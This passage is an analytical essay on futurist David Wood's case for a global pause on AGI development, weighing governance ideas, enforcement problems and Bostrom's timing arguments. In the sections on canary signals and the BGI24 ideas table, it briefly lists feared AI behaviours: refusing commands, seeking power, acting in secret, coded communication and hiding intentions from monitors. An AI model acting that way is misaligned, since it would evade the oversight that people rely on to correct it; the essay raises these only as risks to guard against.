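This rule is sensible when people can tell the two apart in advance, but with a new kind of AI they often can't. The river story also involves only one group of travellers, who can stop on the bank for as long as they like, whereas a company that stops to study the risks may fall behind its rivals. Responsible development might therefore need a pause that binds everyone, though Wood did not yet say so.

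The next day Wood asked how people who disagree about the danger could agree on when to act. He wanted a set of "canary signals", named after the canaries that miners once carried underground because the birds reacted to toxic gas before people did. The signals would be signs that an AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control and that drastic intervention was urgent. Anyone who named a signal in advance would be committing to rethink if it appeared. Wood also planned to ask which signs should make people less worried.

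Respondents to his survey suggested that an AI might refuse commands, seek power, act in secret, communicate in code that nobody could interpret, or become very hard to restore to an earlier version. One pointed to a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the effort doubles while the resistance halves, progress becomes four times as fast. Such a change would be a useful warning sign, but nobody can measure either quantity.

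Other respondents were sceptical. One wrote that language models had already shown unplanned behaviour, and another that the Turing test no longer seemed a good signal. A third noted that people had treated protein folding as a great test for AI until AI largely solved it. Wood's proposal would make it harder to discount a test once AI had passed it, but only if people agreed on the signals and on what to do when one appeared, and they had agreed on neither.

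### Two dangers and "future politics"

By October 2023 Wood was frustrated that intelligent people still dismissed the risk. He concluded that they faced a dilemma. Uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe, but a central authority strong enough to control it could block innovation and become a tyranny, using AI to spy on and manipulate its citizens. He thought that people who most fear tyranny find reasons to believe AI is safe, and that those who most fear AI tend to be too optimistic about regulation.

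Wood warned his own side that AI would be orders of magnitude harder to control than the ozone-damaging chemicals phased out under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty campaigners often cite. He thought greenhouse gases were a closer comparison, and it was not clear that world leaders were cutting those fast enough.

Wood's answer was "future politics", which he had earlier called "superdemocracy". Countries would agree on restrictions, audit one another and punish violations with economic sanctions or other measures. Independent courts, media, academics and election overseers would keep the enforcers from abusing their power. AI would help citizens' assemblies find good ideas and predict the effects of policies. Wood compared this to the green economy, whose promise of cheap energy and new jobs had made action on climate change more attractive.

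The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because someone who buys a cheaper solar panel gains even if nobody else does, while a company that obeys a limit on AI may lose to one that cheats. Limits therefore have to be enforceable before future politics can deliver the benefits. Future politics would also take time to build, and Wood thought time might be short.

Future politics does allow for slowing AI down. Wood said that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made essentially the same proposal in his book *The Coming Wave*. One of Suleyman's ten recommendations was to use "choke points" to delay development and give regulators time. In 2023 Wood treated delay as part of the plan but not its first step.

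### Thirteen ideas at BGI24

In February 2024 Wood joined about eleven other people at BGI24, a summit on beneficial general intelligence, to look for ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. They found fundamental flaws in every approach they raised, and by the end of the session the mood was "pretty despondent".

The first idea in Wood's notes was to require developers to get a licence before buying large quantities of advanced hardware. This could reduce the risk for a few years, but better algorithms would let people build powerful AI with less computing power, and suitable chips would become easier to make.

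Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the computing power that anyone may buy without a licence, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. The requirement would fall below the limit after about 6.6 years, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. If it fell to a quarter each year instead, this would take only about 3.3 years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but more ordinary developers would then need licences.

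Another idea was to build AI as a passive tool, which Wood had wanted to explore in December 2022. His notes now warned that anyone could easily turn such a tool into part of a system that acts, by connecting it to another AI or simply by using it to pursue their own goals. Worldwide surveillance might catch people who broke the rules, but it would invade everyone's privacy and might need a draconian world government to back it up. His notes list nine more ideas, two of which share a row here:

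| Idea | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Develop only narrow AI | It might unexpectedly become general, and rivals might build AGI anyway |
| Check an AI's advice before acting on it | People may miss a catastrophic error, and rivals may skip the check |
| Make AIs ask people whenever they are unsure of approval | This is slow, and some people would give dangerous answers |
| Guard critical infrastructure with hardware that demands proof of safety | An AI might find a danger that nobody had thought to guard against |
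| Watch for warning signs and act promptly | An AI might hide its intentions until it was too late |
| Hope that AIs will value people, or leave them alone | AIs could create more amusing companions, or see people as a threat |
| Appeal to the self-interest of rogue developers | Some of them are not rational |
| Hope that a near-disaster wakes people up | It might become a full disaster, or people might respond badly |

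Wood raised serious objections to every idea except the thirteenth, which was to use well-understood narrow AI to search for better ideas.

Several of these proposals fail because somebody else may not follow them. Wood's second question from December 2022, about controlling the organisations that build AI, raised the same problem. The objections also apply to each idea taken alone. A five-year hardware limit is not a permanent solution, but it could give people time to develop stronger safeguards or negotiate a treaty. Wood recognised this and expected any solution to combine several mechanisms. But he still called a wider understanding of future politics the necessary component, and he did not put a pause ahead of it until August 2025.

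## Why does Wood now put a pause first, and could one work?

Wood (2025), in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, announced his change of priority on 25 August while reviewing a book by Jerome Glenn. Glenn runs the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, and had surveyed experts on how the world should govern AGI. Wood had helped write the 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews. But he now wrote that his views "have evolved", saying that working out how to govern AGI as it arrives mattered less than pausing the development and deployment of any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI.

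Wood's pause would have no fixed length, unlike the six-month one proposed in the 2023 open letter. He wants it to last until the world can "justifiably be highly confident" that any AGI built afterwards will be beneficial. He doesn't say who would decide this or what evidence they would need. A country that wanted to restart could claim to be confident already, and one that had fallen behind could refuse ever to agree.

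Wood doesn't name an event that changed his mind, but he had been losing patience with official efforts. In April 2025, he wrote in *Choose coordination not chaos* (Wood, 2025) that the AI safety summits in the UK in 2023 and South Korea in 2024 were a decent start, but that virtue signalling and ignorance of the risks had overwhelmed the next one, in Paris.

The change was also smaller than it sounds. In November 2024 Wood had compared four policies towards superintelligence:

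- let many organisations pursue it, but urge them all to be careful
- allow only one organisation in the world to pursue it
- forbid specific steps that might lead to it until people know how to make it safe
- stop all major improvements to AI.

Wood thought careful organisations would lose to careless ones under the first option, and the other three seemed to him to need an impossible degree of global cooperation. He thought the fourth would be the hardest to win support for, because it would also block the improvements that could bring cheap energy and better medicine. For the third, he recommended starting from *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI that would ban AIs that can break out of their environment and AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. It would also require licences for training, computing power and applications. The pause he called for in August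 2025 is close to the third option.

### Governing AGI or pausing it

Wood set out the strengths and weaknesses of the two approaches side by side. His main points were:

| | Govern AGI while developers build it | Pause first |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Rules can keep up with AI, and inspectors can check compliance | The public and politicians can enforce a pause, and technical progress can slow |
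| Main benefit | Innovation continues, and society benefits sooner | Safety researchers gain time |
| Main risk | Rules come too late, or a race undermines them | Rogue developers cheat, or progress stagnates |
| Hardest task | Agreeing treaties and audits despite rival national interests | Defining "AGI-capable" research, and avoiding a pause that never ends |
| Precedents | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Montreal Protocol, financial regulation | Nuclear test bans, moratoria on human cloning research, the winding down of the Apollo programme |

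He concluded that a pause offers better long-term safety but is harder to achieve.

The two approaches overlap more than the table suggests, since a worldwide pause would also need treaties and inspectors. But a pause would give inspectors a simpler job, because it is easier to check whether a laboratory has trained a forbidden kind of system than whether an AGI is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

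The precedents for a pause are weak. The United States wound down Apollo after winning the race to the Moon, so nobody had to restrain a rival. Human cloning promised little profit. Nuclear test bans are a closer match, but a nuclear explosion is easier to detect because it shakes the ground and can spread fallout, whereas a company can train an AI inside an ordinary-looking building.

### Five steps to a pause

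Wood thinks a pause needs five things, beginning with public awareness of how superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. He cites as a precedent nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Scientists first described it in the 1980s, and Wood argues that it helped change American and Soviet leaders' attitudes.

The comparison works in one respect. Nuclear winter meant an attacking country could destroy itself even if nobody fired back, and Wood similarly calls the rush to AGI a "suicide race" that is not worth winning. But the superpowers could give up thousands of warheads and still deter each other. A government that paused AGI development would give up something many of its advisers expect to bring wealth and military strength, without having a scientific model of the disaster it was avoiding.

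The second step is to find bottlenecks where governments can apply pressure. Wood suggests large clusters of the chips used to train AI, and the few companies that provide unique services in making the most advanced chips. This is probably the most practical part of his plan, though better algorithms are already weakening it. In December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so control over chips would slow developers even if it didn't stop them.

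Third, Wood wants independent monitors and auditors, and a tamper-proof way to shut systems down remotely. Whoever controlled the shutdown mechanism would have great power over everyone else's computers. Wood had written in April that societies can fail from too much central power as well as too little, and he again relied on independent institutions to restrain the enforcers.

The fourth step is to persuade people that, under these controls, they can get most of the hoped-for benefits of superintelligence more safely. The fifth is to start with simpler agreements among fewer countries and strengthen them as public understanding grows.

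In his April plan, Wood had explained how such agreements might grow. Countries could start with a modest promise, such as not putting AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Representatives of the places with the most powerful AI developers would have to agree unanimously, and new representatives would take over if they deadlocked. Each country would enforce the rules at home, and the participating countries would impose economic sanctions on any that refused to join or cheated. Wood thought it would be enough to sign up the G7, China and India, along with countries such as Australia, South Korea and Brazil.

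He also proposed rating the reputations of people, companies and countries on what they did about AI rather than what they said. Others would shun anyone with a poor rating and anyone who kept doing business with them. Whistleblowers would help expose cheating.

A ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches would be a good place to start, but agreeing to it wouldn't show that countries were ready to pause AGI, because they would be giving up very little. Requiring unanimity would let each leading country veto any measure that made it give up more. Sanctions would be least effective against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both could do serious damage to anyone who sanctioned them, and Wood himself insisted in 2024 that an agreement must include both. Ratings face a similar problem, because customers may be least willing to shun the company with the best AI.

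Starting small could still help if the first signatories included the leading developers. If they did not, those developers would simply carry on.

### Could anyone enforce it?

When Wood published his estimate of around 2/3 for the chance of a pause, one commenter replied that the figure should be 0.01, and another called a pause "actually impossible". Their confidence surprised Wood. He answered with the nuclear winter precedent and the five steps, and complained that some critics had closed minds or had accepted that humans are powerless.

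Wood's reply adequately answers the claim that a pause is impossible, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 2/3. He says all five steps are needed, so their probabilities multiply. To reach 2/3, each step would need about a 92% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded (0.92⁵ is roughly 0.66). If each had only a 40% chance, the total would be about 1%, which is the critic's figure. Wood didn't calculate his estimate this way, and he may have meant a looser slowdown that could happen without all five steps. But it is hard to believe that every step is more than 90% likely, especially as Wood says the task will probably be the hardest in human history.

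Other commenters argued that some AI organisations are ungovernable. Wood replied that none of them is, "given sufficient public will and/or political will", and pointed out that powerful companies in China and the United States already obey their governments. He added that small laboratories would probably lack the computing power to reach a breakthrough first.

This answer is convincing about companies. In a 2026 podcast interview that Tom Reed summarised, the guest suggested that fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders might be able to slow frontier AI substantially. But Wood's reply doesn't cover governments that want AGI for themselves. In 2023 he named secret military groups as one reason why stopping AI would be difficult, and a state's control over its companies doesn't stop its own army from developing AGI. The argument about small laboratories also weakens the longer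 a pause lasts, because the computing power they need will keep getting cheaper.

Public will is hard to measure, but some clearly exists. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 and reported that almost 65,000 people had signed it by the end of the month. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be built safely. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that researchers must first work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), the British peer Lord Hunt urged the UK to lead a pause on the most advanced models.

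Wood and Chace also discussed the chances of a pause with Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, in London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*. Her group proposes not building powerful AI systems "until we know how to keep them safe", which is similar to Wood's condition for ending a pause. Wood argues mainly from the danger to people, but the episode's reading list also includes Elmore's article arguing that a pause is the only safe approach to AI that might be sentient. The episode's notes don't give a figure for P(pause) from Elmore, so the 2/3 is Wood's alone. PauseAI has held protests in cities from London to Sydney, but about 30 people attended the one outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, which is far short of the public pressure Wood is counting on.

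### Where to draw the line

Bill Trowbridge, another commenter, asked Wood how anyone could tell better AI from AGI. He wrote that without a clear boundary, developers will probably keep improving AI until it becomes AGI. Wood answered that people don't give up whenever they meet a hard problem, and again recommended *A Narrow Path*.

Wood could have added that laws often set limits where there is no natural threshold. His April plan mentions speed limits and limits on drinking before driving. Neither marks the exact point at which driving becomes dangerous, but both prevent accidents. But police know they should measure speed or alcohol, whereas nobody has agreed on what to measure in an AI. Wood had also admitted in November 2024 that an apparently harmless change might give an AI dangerous abilities.

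Two events in late 2026 have made the problem more pressing. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Kaplan offered Anthropic's cooperation but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

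The other event came in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill sets its threshold for banned systems too low.

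Both proposals are good news for Wood, because people who could bring about a pause are now arguing about where to set the limits. But OpenAI's plan would let developers continue past each limit once they showed that their safeguards were adequate, while Wood wants them to stop until the world is confident about AGI itself.

### Why "pause" is a bad slogan

Four months before he put a pause first in August, Wood rejected "Pause AI" as a campaign slogan because it was "too negative". He preferred "Choose coordination not chaos, so AI brings abundance for all". He still held this view in November 2025, when he wrote that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" are likely to resist, particularly if they expect AI to cure ageing or solve climate change.

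Wood returned to a comparison with clean energy that he had made in 2023. Most people wouldn't give up cheap, dirty fuel for the planet's sake, and some looked for faults in climate science so that they wouldn't have to. Once clean energy became cheaper, they had a selfish reason to switch. Wood hopes AGI developers will likewise switch to safer AI out of self-interest, so that nobody has to plead with them to pause.

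He uses "safer AI" to mean systems that people can understand and control, and that have no will of their own. One example is tool AI, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants people to build instead of AGI (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025). Another is Bengio's "Scientist AI". Wood also mentions technology from SingularityNET, the company he advises.

This would remove the usual incentive to cheat, because a developer that switched to a better product would gain even if its rivals didn't switch. But while a home runs equally well on electricity from coal or the sun, many customers want AI because it can work without supervision, which tool AI can't do without becoming less of a tool. In February 2024, Wood himself recorded the objection that people can easily turn a passive tool into part of a system that acts.

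The analogy also makes a pause look less necessary. Developers will abandon dangerous AI voluntarily if safer AI becomes the better product soon enough, but otherwise governments will still have to stop them. Wood admits that his comparison is too simple, that powerful groups will resist, and that the boundary between safe and dangerous AI is hard to describe.

### Ageing and the cost of waiting

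In *Removing the pressure to rush* (February 2026), Wood argued that some people accept the risks of superintelligence because they see no other hope of defeating ageing. They may believe that each day of delay means about 100,000 more deaths. Wood suggested that the rush might slow if researchers could show that existing AI and biotechnology were enough to make real progress against ageing, because these people would then have less reason to accept the risks.

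Wood wants to show this with mice. The experiment would combine eight treatments in ordinary mice aged 18 months, which normally live to about 30 months. Success would mean at least doubling the time they have left. In human terms, people treated at 50 would live on average to 110 instead of 80. An earlier trial of four treatments had additive effects but fell short of this target. Wood thinks a follow-up project, finishing by the end of 2030, is more likely to reach it than the current one.

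Wood is the part-time Executive Director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which would run the experiment. He discloses this at the start of his post and ends its main argument by asking readers to donate. His interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than he provides, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. He calls the idea a hypothesis and supports it mainly with conversations he has had. He also acknowledges that profit, geopolitics and prestige drive developers too, and extending a mouse's life would do little to change those motives. If AI helped produce the result, that success might even make people more eager for stronger AI.

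Wood described this work as a complement to AI regulation and "selective AI pauses", a milder phrase than the "global pause" of August. He has said little about pausing since. His blog posts in September and October 2026 don't discuss it, and the London Futurists podcast has mostly covered how AI will affect jobs and the economy in 2026. In September, London Futurists co-organised a conference, *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, where one question was how to stop "powerful short-sighted forces" from ignoring or subverting society's decisions about technology.

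The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the deaths caused by delay much more seriously as a reason to build superintelligence. For the purposes of the paper, he considers only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

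(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But the calculation compares launching now with never launching, and Wood wants only to delay the launch.

Whether a temporary pause is worthwhile depends on how the deaths during the wait compare with the gain in safety. Bostrom says that about 170,000 people die each day from all causes, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of humanity. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths immediately, a one-year pause would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is high and that researchers can make good use of the year should accept the delay.

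Bostrom's own models are less favourable to waiting, partly because they use an annual death rate of 1 in 40. The real rate is closer to 1 in 130, so the models overstate the loss of life during a short pause about threefold.

Bostrom's more important disagreement with Wood is about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an actual AGI to study, and in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then wait for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that people may decide a pause that came too early was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Pausing too early could also push the work into secret or military programmes. Wood would stop before anyone builds a self-improving AGI. His case is strong if such a system could escape during testing, or if its owners couldn't resist using it. If researchers could reliably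 contain it, Bostrom's later pause would probably teach them more.

Bostrom does agree that progress against ageing could justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. A good result in Wood's mice might therefore give people a good reason to be patient, as well as making them feel less desperate. But the result would have to carry over to humans, and on Wood's illustrative timetable, widely available treatments would make people only about five years younger by 2035.
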